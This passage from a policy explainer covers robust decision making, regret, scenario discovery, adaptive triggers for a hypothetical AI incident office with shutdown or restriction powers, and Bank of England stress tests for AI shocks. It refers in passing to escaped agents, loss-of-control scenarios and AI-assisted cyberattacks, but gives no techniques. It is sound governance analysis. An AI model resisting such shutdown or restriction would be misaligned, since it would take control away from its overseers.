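2. Choose combinations of values. Five uncertainties with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, so analysts usually take a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand, spread evenly over the ranges. Each combination is one future.
3. Run every policy in every future. Three policies and 1,000 futures give 3,000 results.
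4. Decide what counts as failure, and find out what the failing futures have in common.
5. Change the policy to deal with the weakness and run everything again.

People choose the policy themselves, repeating the cycle until they have one whose remaining failures they can accept. In Lempert and colleagues' version, the participants return to their goals and options each time they see new results, and may find that they left out an option or cared about the wrong measure.

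### Regret and a worked example

Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best available policy in that future. If L(p, f) is the loss from policy p in future f, then the regret is

R(p, f) = L(p, f) − min over all policies of L(·, f)

Suppose a government is deciding what power to give the incident office. With *court orders only*, the office must persuade a judge before anyone has to switch a model off. With *immediate shutdown*, the office's director can order a shutdown at once. With *staged restriction*, the director can limit a model at once, for example by blocking it from acting on other people's computers, but needs a judge's approval to shut it down.

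The table gives each power's loss in three futures, with the regret in brackets. The losses are invented points that combine the harm from an attack with the harm from interrupting a model that people rely on.

| Power | Slow incident | Fast incident | False alarm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders only | 10 (0) | 90 (60) | 0 (0) | 60 |
| Immediate shutdown | 20 (10) | 30 (0) | 60 (60) | 60 |
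| Staged restriction | 15 (5) | 40 (10) | 10 (10) | 10 |

In a fast incident, for example, immediate shutdown is the best power, with a loss of 30. Court orders have a loss of 90, so their regret is 60. Staged restriction isn't the best power in any of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 10. A government that follows the *minimax regret* rule, which selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, would choose it.

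The government could instead compare the worst losses, which are 90, 60 and 40, and would again choose staged restriction. But the two rules can give different results. If we add a fourth future, a catastrophe in which every power loses 200, the worst loss becomes 200 for all three, so comparing worst losses no longer distinguishes them. The ranking by regret stays the same, because all three powers lose the same amount in the new future and so have zero regret there. In climate economics, where researchers have used both rules, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that planning for the worst loss is often too conservative. It also concludes that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a single robust answer.

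A government willing to use probabilities can calculate expected losses. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a slow incident is 30 per cent, and call the chance of a fast one x. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.7 − x, and the expected losses are:

- court orders only: 3 + 90x
- staged restriction: 11.5 + 30x
- immediate shutdown: 48 − 30x

Court orders have the lowest expected loss if x, the chance of a fast incident, is below about 14 per cent. Staged restriction has the lowest between about 14 and 61 per cent, and immediate shutdown has the lowest above that. Two ministers who put the chance at 20 and 50 per cent could therefore both support staged restriction.

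### Scenario discovery

A table of 1,000 futures, unlike a table of three, is too long to interpret by reading, so analysts search it by computer. In *scenario discovery*, they look for a simple description of the futures in which a policy fails, often using an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method.

Suppose court orders fail in 200 of 1,000 runs. The algorithm starts with all 1,000 and tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 per cent of the runs, from the top or bottom of each uncertainty's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats the process on those runs. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut has little effect. After many cuts, the remaining limits on a few of the uncertainties define a *box*. For example, the box might contain the futures in which harm doubles in less than 10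 hours and the court takes more than a day to answer.

Two numbers describe how good the box is. Its *coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its *density* is the share of the runs inside it that fail. If the box holds 180 runs and 150 of them are failures, its coverage is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent, and its density is 150 out of 180, or 83 per cent. More cutting usually raises the density and lowers the coverage, so an analyst has to decide which matters more. The other 820 runs include 50 failures, about 6 per cent, and the analyst can run the algorithm again on those runs to look for a second kind of failure.

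A box with two or three limits is easy to turn into a scenario for a tabletop exercise, but one with seven is hard to explain and may include some limits by chance. The analyst can check for this by running 1,000 new futures and seeing whether the same limits still separate failures from successes.

The scenarios in a written set depend on what its authors found interesting. Scenario discovery depends less on that, because it starts from the policy's failures. The density of 83 per cent is the share of sampled futures in the box in which the policy failed. It isn't the chance that the policy will fail, because the analyst chose which futures to sample.

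### A water plan for Southern California

Water planners have used the method on real decisions. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water in a region of Southern California that was changing from farmland to suburbs. In 2005 it wrote a 25-year plan to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, but it did not account for climate change. RAND helped the agency test the plan again in 2007.

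Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND built a computer model of the region's water and ran the plan in 200 futures that differed in six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where the combined cost of supplying water and coping with shortages was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

Only three of the six uncertainties mattered much. The plan would do poorly if precipitation declined by at least 10 per cent, the share of it that reached groundwater declined by at least 3 per cent, and climate change reduced imported water by more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan would do reasonably well. The agency's managers could discuss these conditions without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

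RAND then tested some changes. One kept the same early investments but added a check every five years of whether the projected gap between supply and demand had passed a set size, with corrective action if it had. This alone reduced the number of failures to about 30. Making every extra investment on RAND's list at the start would have removed nearly all of them, but that plan would also have been the hardest to carry out. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 futures.

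The regular checks made a much larger difference than the extra projects the agency added to them. But in the model the agency always notices the gap and acts, whereas a real board might put off an expensive decision until after an election. RAND also wrote the account of its own work, in which it reports that the analysis helped build agreement even among customers who doubted climate change, and that many other water agencies have since begun using the method. RAND doesn't report whether the revised plan supplied water more cheaply than the old one would have.

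### Adaptive plans, signposts and triggers

The water agency's plan is an *adaptive plan*, which sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if what is watched changes. A *signpost* is the indicator to watch, here the gap between supply and demand. A *trigger* is the signpost value at which a prepared action starts.

The incident office's triggers would have to work within hours instead of years. Suppose the law starts with court orders but gives the director the power of immediate shutdown when a signpost passes its trigger. The signpost might be the number of hospitals that report the same fault within an hour. If the trigger is low, the power switches on in 90 per cent of fast incidents but also in 40 per cent of false alarms. A higher trigger switches it on in 60 per cent of fast incidents and 10 per cent of false alarms. To keep the sums simple, assume that neither trips in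 a slow incident, and that the director uses the power whenever it is available. The losses in the earlier table then give these averages:

| Plan | Average loss in a fast incident | Average loss in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low trigger | 36 | 24 |
| High trigger | 54 | 6 |
| Staged restriction, no trigger | 40 | 10 |

Compared with the best power, the low trigger adds 24 points to the average loss in a false alarm, and the high trigger adds the same in a fast incident. Staged restriction never adds more than 10. To beat staged restriction by this measure, a trigger would have to catch more than 83 per cent of fast incidents and go off in fewer than 17 per cent of false alarms. Few offices could know whether an indicator they had never used was that accurate.

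Late warnings can be just as damaging. If the trigger trips so late that shutting the model down saves only 20 points instead of 60, even a perfectly accurate signpost leaves a loss of 70 points in a fast incident. A signpost that relied on developers' reports would have tripped too late in July. Victims' reports would have arrived sooner but contained more mistakes.

AI developers already use a kind of trigger called an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises particular safeguards if its models reach a particular dangerous capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. It adds that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures that Anthropic can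 verify. These triggers start only the developer's own actions, so a government that wants to respond at the same moment has to decide beforehand which official actions it will take and under what law.

Developers can also plan their releases to stay just below a fixed threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes moving thresholds, which tighten requirements when AI capabilities surge and relax them when progress slows. These would be harder to plan around. But the proposed indicator can't by itself distinguish a real acceleration across the industry from companies racing one another, or from ideas spreading between them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* responds that a standard warning sign in banking, rapid growth in credit compared with the economy, is ambiguous too. The ambiguity still matters if a race calls for an agreement between companies and a real acceleration calls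 for more inspectors.

An institution can also adjust in small steps instead of waiting for one trigger. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a rule for how much authority to give an AI system whose behaviour is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The rule gave the AI less authority when the evidence about it got worse, and more when the evidence improved. An office could use a similar rule to decide how many reports its sorting tool may close without a person checking them. However, the researchers created the AI's behaviour themselves, so the simulation can't show how the rule would cope with a tool that sorts well for two years and then misses an important report.

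### What exists for AI governance

In robust decision making, analysts run rival policies through a model of many futures, then search for the conditions that make each one fail. Nobody appears to have published a full study of this kind for an AI policy, but several papers from 2026 carry out parts of one.

Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles without a simulation. They ask which abilities a government would need in an AI crisis, such as containing a model that has already been deployed. Their 28 scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios they found interesting, they picked three yes-or-no questions for each kind of threat and looked for scenarios with every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few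 hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval.

The team then judged whether each ability would help in each scenario, how much, and with what side effects. They had time for only 13 of 65 abilities, each rated at most twice, and they describe the results as illustrative. A few general abilities, such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The order changed when they counted an ability only in scenarios where it would stop the crisis by itself. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing a deployed model met it in 32 per cent. The method identifies which abilities a government should have ready but does not set triggers for acquiring them.

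Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for combinations of policy measures that might reduce harms from AI. For political manipulation with AI, they started with 31 measures suggested by members of the public, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. These measures can be combined in just over 2 billion ways. They searched the possibilities with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better combinations and mixes them to make new ones. To judge each combination, they had a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model aligned with ratings from members of the public then scored how much less severe and widespread the harm seemed.

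The total score was a weighted sum of the reduction in harm, the cost and the measures' popularity. With equal weights, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures. When reducing harm had the most weight, it selected a long and varied list. Barnett and colleagues suggest using the results to start a discussion, and acknowledge that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm. Their method is almost the reverse of the one in the water study. It tests a vast number of policies against only three stories about each harm, so a policy that does well in all three could still fail in a fourth.

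*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) is the closest thing to an exploratory model of an institution. It models a science funding agency that people regard as politically biased and that uses AI to review research proposals. Scientists can refuse to review or flood the agency with proposals, and the public can accept the AI reviews, reject them or sue. In the standard run, scientists keep reviewing, but all of them submit extra proposals. The load rises to 2.5 times its normal level, while people and AI together can handle only about 1.6 times the normal level. Public trust also collapses.

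Ray then made public acceptance rebuild trust in the AI reviews about twice as fast, as a more open introduction of the technology might. Trust recovered completely, but the backlog did not change. The incident office could therefore misjudge its success if it relied on an opinion poll. Ray also varied pairs of parameters over grids of 121 combinations to find where the outcome flips. This is much of what robust decision making requires, though the paper explores how the system behaves and doesn't search for the best policy. Ray made up the model's parameters and has not yet fitted them to real data.

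### Invented models

The obvious objection is that running a wrong model a thousand times does not make its results right. RAND researchers argued about this in the 1980s, when RAND had detailed computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned whether a model could give useful insight if nobody trusted its predictions.

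The science-funding model shows how much results can depend on the way chance is simulated. Ray ran it 100 times from the same starting point, with chance deciding which people copied one another. In 38 runs the agency regained trust but kept its backlog, and in 62 it had neither trust nor capacity. Under a cruder but more common way of simulating chance, the agency appeared to recover fully in roughly half the runs, and in about one in six it went on processing grants after losing the public's trust. Neither outcome occurred with the more detailed method. An analyst who had tried only one method might have given a minister confident but wrong advice.

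One reply is to treat the model itself as uncertain. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) lists alternative structures for a model of climate and the economy, without giving them probabilities. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the structures. This favours faster cuts in emissions. The incident office could do the same with little effort by writing three versions of how attacks spread. If staged restriction does best in only one of them, the office's choice depends on which version is right, and it doesn't know that.

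Researchers can also test parts of a model against the past. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI simulations of policy, built from 1,233 laws and other official measures. The simulation has to predict whether a measure will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. The test cases date from 2024 or later, and people have checked 679 cases against the evidence. A model with extra training on the historical record predicted effects best. Simulations that gave each company or agency its own AI agent, and let the agents negotiate, did no better. The negotiations show how a coalition might form, but they can also make a simulation look realistic without making it more accurate. The paper cites a review of 35 studies that used such agents. In 15 of them, the simulation had no better support than that it looked plausible.

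An office with no such record can still replay the July attack in its model, using only what people knew at the time. If the model shows the office stopping the agents on the Saturday, the model is flawed. Reproducing one attack correctly is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the modeller already knew what happened.

Adding detail to answer these criticisms could make the model harder to understand. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, warns that as predictive models grow, fewer people understand them, and even the modellers may forget assumptions they made at the start to keep the computing manageable. A large exploratory model could have the same problem. If the director can't explain in a minute or two why court orders fail in the model, the model is probably too complicated for an office of 40 people.

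Running a model more times can't account for something that nobody put in it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this point about decision theory in general, which studies choices among "known unknowns". Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. A thousand simulated flu epidemics with different death rates would also have missed that possibility. This is a good reason to run premortems and exercises first and add their findings to the model.

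### Arbitrary ranges

Analysts also have to choose how far each uncertainty can vary, and this choice can change how often a policy fails. An analyst who wanted a particular result could therefore get it without changing the model. Suppose a policy relies on court orders, which fail whenever harm doubles in less than 12 hours. If the analyst samples doubling times evenly between 1 and 24 hours, the policy fails in 48 per cent of futures. If the range is 1 to 100 hours, it fails in only 11 per cent.

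The 12-hour boundary is the same in both cases, so it is a better result to report than the percentage. An official can then look for evidence on whether attacks that fast are plausible. The boundary still depends on the model. An analyst who samples only doubling times above 12 hours will never find it, so the sampled ranges should be wide enough to include futures in which the policy fails.

Testing a wide range of values can also expose an assumption hidden in a single number. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew the scheme, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims. RAND could not predict what a future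 Congress would do, so it tested compensation from 0 to 100 per cent of these victims' losses and varied 16 other uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues report that the scheme saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption about compensation except zero. Congress renewed it, though it might have done so without the analysis.

Written scenarios have the same problem. When the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 scenarios to decide what abilities the country needed in an emergency, 12 of them were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues don't weight their scenarios, but acknowledge that this isn't neutral, because a threat that appears in more scenarios counts for more. They also chose the most severe scenario when several fitted the same combination of answers, which probably favours abilities that are useful in a catastrophe.

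### Regret depends on the options listed

Adding a bad option can change how the others rank by maximum regret. Suppose the government has considered only court orders and immediate shutdown, which tie with a maximum regret of 60. It then considers an automatic cut-off, which stops any suspected model without human approval. The cut-off's losses are 20 in a slow incident, 10 in a fast one and 100 in a false alarm, so its maximum regret is 100 and it ranks last. But it lowers the smallest achievable loss in a fast incident from 30 to 10. This raises the maximum regret of court orders to 80 and leaves that of immediate shutdown at 60, so immediate shutdown now ranks first.

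A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme measure to make a favoured one look better. Analysts can guard against it by removing options that the government could never adopt, then repeating the comparison with each remaining option left out in turn. They should also show the losses next to the regrets, since adding an option doesn't change the losses. Staged restriction passes this test. Its maximum regret would rise only to 40 even if a new option had no losses at all, and would still be lower than that of either of the other two options.

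The opposite mistake, leaving a good option off the list, is probably more common. If nobody had thought of staged restriction, both remaining powers would have looked equally bad, and no calculation would have shown what was missing. Regret compares a policy only with the best option on the list, so inventing better options is often a more useful way to spend time than working on the arithmetic.

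### The case for using probabilities

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a policy if another is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. Choosing among the remaining policies is the hard part, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), which compares three leading rules: the best average result under a chosen set of probabilities, the best worst case, and the smallest maximum regret.

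People who favour probabilities argue that the other two rules ignore useful information. An official may not know the chance of a fast incident, but usually knows it is higher than the chance of an asteroid hitting the data centre. If both are on the list, a rule based only on the largest regret ignores that difference, and leaving the asteroid off the list already requires a judgement about probability. Expected losses also help with budgets, because a minister choosing between a weekend shift and a new ambulance needs some idea of how often each would be used.

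Minimax regret can even select a policy that would not have the lowest expected loss under any set of probabilities. Suppose staged restriction barely works on escaped agents, so its loss in a fast incident is 85 instead of 40. Its maximum regret is now 55, still lower than the 60 for each of the other two policies, so it is still selected. But whatever probabilities the government gives to the three futures, either court orders or immediate shutdown has a lower expected loss. Minimax regret compares only each policy's largest regret, so staged restriction is selected for a 5-point advantage there, despite its poor results in other futures.

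The argument against relying on probabilities for advanced AI is that they may be little better than guesses. Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. They also note that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year, so a low guess can exclude a danger from the assessment. People can also drop the caveats as they pass an estimate up an organisation. Popper describes how junior analysts often know the weaknesses of their sources while the leaders who act on the summary don't.

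Much of this dispute goes away if analysts bring in probabilities at the end and look for the values at which the decision changes. With the original losses and a 30 per cent chance of a slow incident, court orders have the lowest expected loss if the chance of a fast incident is below 14 per cent, staged restriction if it is between 14 and 61 per cent, and immediate shutdown if it is higher. A minister who thinks the chance is 10 per cent should prefer court orders, but choosing staged restriction would add only 2.5 points to the expected loss. If the real chance is 50 per cent, the expected loss would be 21.5 points higher with court orders than with staged restriction. An official who wants immediate shutdown has to argue that the chance is above 61 per cent, and colleagues can ask what evidence would support a figure that high.

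## How financial regulators test for AI shocks

Finance shows how stress-testing works when the tester can act on the result. A supervisor can make a bank that does badly hold more capital, whereas a minister who dislikes the result of a computer analysis can ignore it. In Britain, regulators and members of parliament spent much of 2026 disagreeing in public about how to include AI in the tests.

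### How a capital test works

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. Supervisors compare it with the bank's loans and investments, weighted by risk. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14 per cent. The supervisor describes a deep recession, and the bank calculates that it would lose £9 billion on bad loans and earn £3 billion from its other business. That leaves £8 billion of capital. If the pass mark, known as the hurdle rate, is 7 per cent, the bank passes with £1 billion to spare. If the scenario also includes a collapse of AI companies that costs the bank another £2 billion, its ratio drops to 6 per cent and it fails. The supervisor can then make it rebuild its capital, for example by paying smaller dividends.

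The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* describes the design of the 2025 test. Seven banking groups, which together provide 75 per cent of lending to the UK's real economy, calculated how they would fare in a five-year scenario that had to be "severe but plausible". The Bank made its own estimates as well as collecting the banks', which limits how far a bank can overstate its resilience. It also aims to make its scenarios harsher as risks in the economy grow, so that banks build up capital before a crisis and can use it during one.

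A good result can also lead to cuts in the resources kept for a crisis. After the 2025 test showed that banks could withstand the scenario, the Bank of England announced the first cut since the 2008 crisis in the capital they must hold, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. An institution that agrees to a stress test should expect similar scrutiny of its resources. If the AI incident office passes, for example, the finance ministry may ask why it needs 40 staff.

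### Tests of markets and of operations

A bank can pass a capital test and still be caught in a crisis that starts elsewhere. It may be sensible for each investment fund to sell its bonds when prices fall, but if they all sell together there may be nobody left to buy. The Bank looks for such problems with a *system-wide exploratory scenario*, which examines how banks, funds and other investors would react to the same shock and to one another. Robinson's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* reports that the first such exercise found the sterling corporate bond market could suffer "a jump to illiquidity", in which sellers suddenly struggle to find buyers.

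Capital also does little to help a bank that has lost its payment records. The Bank of England tests for such operational failures with what is now called the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). The 2022 scenario was corrupted data in a retail payments scheme, and the 2024 scenario was a disruption to wholesale services. The 2026 test, which is still under way, covers the failure of a cloud computing provider.

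| Test | Question | Who takes part | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Would each large bank have enough capital after a severe recession? | Seven banking groups in 2025 | The Bank raises or lowers the capital that banks must hold. |
| Whole market | Would firms' reactions to a shock make it worse? | Banks, asset managers and other investors | Regulators consider changing how a market works. |
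| Operations | Could firms keep vital services running, or restore them in time? | Important firms, by invitation and in rotation | The Bank publishes common weaknesses and may revise how much disruption it will tolerate. |

An AI shock could fall under any of the three kinds of stress test. A crash in AI shares would mostly belong to the first, AI trading agents to the second and AI-assisted cyberattacks to the third. So a call for "an AI stress test" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

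### Parliament's demand and the Bank's reply

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in finance. According to *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026), the committee found that 75 per cent of UK financial firms were using AI and accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach". The committee said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks".

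Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, which it would use to inform its existing tests. It was also working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests, and using simulations to study AI trading agents.

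A good argument for using the existing tests is that an AI shock could come during an energy crisis or a war, and a test of AI alone would miss the combination. But when AI is one of several shocks in a test, it is harder to tell how much of the damage it caused, and easier for a busy committee to leave it out of the next test.

The two sides also differed about urgency. Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though the risks could grow rapidly. That answer is reasonable for trading agents, which can't cause a crash until firms use them, but weaker for cyberattacks, because attackers can use AI whether or not a bank has adopted it. By July the Bank itself was warning that advances since December had significantly increased the risk from cyberattacks.

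### How trading agents could herd

*Herding* happens when many traders make the same move at the same time. Suppose ten AI agents each manage a fund that owns the same share, which costs £100. Whenever one of the funds sells, the price falls by £1. In one market, all ten agents sell if the price falls to £97. In another, the first agent sells at £98, the second at £96, the third at £94 and so on down to £80. The table gives the final price after some bad news.

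| Price after the news | Ten identical agents | Ten different agents |
|---|---|---|
| £98 | £98 | £97 |
| £97 | £87 | £95 |

When the news pushes the price to £97, all the identical agents sell and the price drops to £87. In the mixed market, the first agent's sale takes the price to £96, which prompts the second to sell. The price then stops at £95, because the third doesn't sell until the price reaches £94.

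In the first row, where the news is slightly milder, the identical agents do nothing and look safer than the mixed group. A tester who tried only that shock would recommend the more dangerous market. A firm that tested its own agent in isolation would also miss the problem, because one sale moves the price by only £1.

Officials worry that models will respond to market stress in similar ways, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). This may happen simply because several firms build agents on the same model and feed them the same news, even if the agents don't communicate and the firms don't copy one another.

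Breeden says the Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find what conditions would make AI agents herd. The work could also explore how to build the public interest into the agents' objectives. In the example, each agent might have to wait if the price had just fallen by more than £5. If the identical agents sold one after another, the price would stop at £94 instead of £87. But a firm whose agent waits may get a worse price than a rival whose agent doesn't, so every firm has a reason to drop the rule unless a regulator imposes it on all of them.

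The letter gives no results from these simulations, and the researchers have little real behaviour to base them on. In July the Bank reported that trading firms were using the more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance, and not for fully autonomous trading. Researchers can still use a simulation to find combinations of rules that would be dangerous, but they can't yet use it to estimate how likely firms are to adopt them.

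### A 45 per cent fall in American shares

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) estimates how a crash in AI shares would affect Britain. In the scenario, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. The US stock market falls by 45 per cent over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to governments', and the dollar weakens. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of the fall in GDP and lower share prices for about 36 per cent.

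Bank of England staff did this analysis without asking banks for new calculations. They found that the economic damage was no worse than in the scenarios used in the 2025 capital test and a 2024 desk exercise, and noted that UK banks had been resilient to both. Reusing old tests in this way is quick. The incident office could do the same by checking whether a new kind of attack would produce more reports than its last exercise did.

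However, recessions of equal size can hurt different borrowers, and therefore different lenders. A housing crash hits mortgage lenders, while an AI crash would first hit whoever had lent to data centres and software companies. The same report warns that financial firms may not know how exposed they are to AI, because AI companies raise money from many sources, often in opaque ways. The scenario also assumed that government bond markets would work normally throughout, and the Bank acknowledges that the consequences could have been more serious if they hadn't.

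The estimate may also soon be out of date. Analysts' forecast of 2028 investment by the largest AI-focused technology companies rose from under $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by July, and the companies are borrowing more of the money.

### Scenarios for AI-assisted cyberattacks

The financial industry has also written AI scenarios. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together firms and authorities, has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. They are in a library, dated October 2025, that any firm can use for its own tests. Small firms therefore don't have to invent a scenario, and firms that use the same one can compare their results.

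Models have improved since those scenarios came out. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models had completed two simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. One model, GPT-5.5, took under 11 minutes to finish a separate task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so a real bank would be a harder target. Still, a firm that uses one of these scenarios should check whether the scenario's timetable assumes a human attacker.

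The Bank's July report adds three scenarios, without probabilities or estimates of loss:

- Defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead. The main cost is the constant strain of fixing software.
- Large firms protect themselves, but an attack on a shared supplier, or on energy or telecoms, disrupts several of them at once.
- AI improves quickly, attackers get hold of it early and firms don't keep up. Known but unfixed weaknesses accumulate, and an attack could spread through payments and trading.

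In all three scenarios, firms have to repair software much more often. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in a single month, about 20 times its usual number. More repairs mean more chances to break something, as happened at the US National Security Agency in November. A firm that can run only one new test could therefore test an emergency repair to a critical system, since it will need to be able to make such repairs whichever scenario comes closest to what happens.

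### The 2027 operational test

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. The Bank plans to include a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models) in its 2027 stress test, CORST, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual firms and the whole sector would respond and restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 per cent of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

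The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* sets out the standing rules for these tests. The Bank invites all systemically important firms in rotation, and they can decline. Institutions it doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers, which would be one way to involve AI developers. The tests are exploratory, so they mainly produce common lessons, whereas a capital test produces a figure for each bank.

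In the 2024 test, participants modelled the disruption, supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond. One lesson was that firms need to understand disconnection better. A bank that suspects an infection at a payment system has good reason to cut the link, but if many banks do so, payments stop even where the infection has not spread. The FCA also had to confirm how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a firm prioritises the transactions that matter most for financial stability. Without that answer, a firm in a real crisis might have hesitated to do so.

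These tests take more than a year to produce findings. The Bank launched the 2026 test in April and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. If the AI test follows the same timetable, its findings will appear in summer 2028, about 15 months after it starts. The July report cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow roughly 13-fold between the test's launch and its findings. The Bank could publish urgent lessons as soon as the workshops end and leave the full analysis for later.

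An exercise planned for December 2026 should give some answers sooner. It will examine how the financial authorities would coordinate if several frontier AI incidents happened at once, according to Business Quarter. Public bodies often test the firms they oversee more readily than they test themselves. But their own delays can also prolong a disruption, since a bank that restores its systems in a day gains little if three regulators take two days to decide whether it may reconnect.

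The Treasury Committee has so far got only part of what it asked for. It wanted tests of market shocks, but the 2027 test is about operations. The Bank's current whole-market test, which covers private lending and investment, does include a fall in AI valuations as part of a wider recession. AI turmoil was also an option for the next whole-market test, but Claims Journal reported in October that the Bank had not decided.

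### Work by other authorities

The European Central Bank published studies of AI adoption and AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026. According to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), the cyberattack study examines how an incident at one institution could become a financial problem for many. It uses reports that EU law requires banks to file. About a fifth of major bank incidents between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 started at outside suppliers. This figure covers incidents of all kinds, so it doesn't measure attacks by AI, but it is a reason to include a supplier's failure in test scenarios.

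The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on guidance. In June it began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI, including some related to cyber risk. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 officials in August that frontier models could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). In the United States, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has highlighted the danger of an AI bubble, as Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports. Such warnings can help justify a stress test but don't identify the firms that would fail it.

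### Preparing for the test instead of the crisis

People who face regular tests learn what the examiner looks for, so a bank's results can come to reflect how well it prepares for tests. The bank may sell risky loans just before the test measures its balance sheet and buy similar ones afterwards, or hire staff whose main skill is producing calculations that supervisors accept.

Supervisors want institutions to prepare for tests in some ways. A bank that raises £2 billion of capital to pass is safer, and that capital will absorb losses from a housing crash or an AI crash. Preparing for an operational test may help with a much narrower range of failures. For example, a team that has rehearsed losing one cloud provider may be no better at handling corrupted data.

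The Bank's tests have some protection against this. The Bank checks banks' estimates against its own, changes the capital scenario as risks in the economy change, and chooses a new subject for each operational test. It is also updating its CBEST programme to reflect what attackers can now do. In CBEST, testers use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a firm's systems. These measures do not fully solve the problem, because firms usually know the subject in advance. A supervisor can also keep part of the scenario secret until the day of the test, but this makes results harder to compare between tests.

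Another criticism is that tests may find weaknesses that nobody then fixes. Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, quotes Carl Hunt, a director at a resilience consultancy, who calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and says many of the same weaknesses have persisted for years. Thirteen tests recorded 469 successful attack tactics, an average of 36 each. Hunt's firm has an interest in more testing, but the Bank's own review also found that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. The Bank publishes the usual findings every year, yet the tested firms still seem to have prepared too little.

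### What carries over to other institutions

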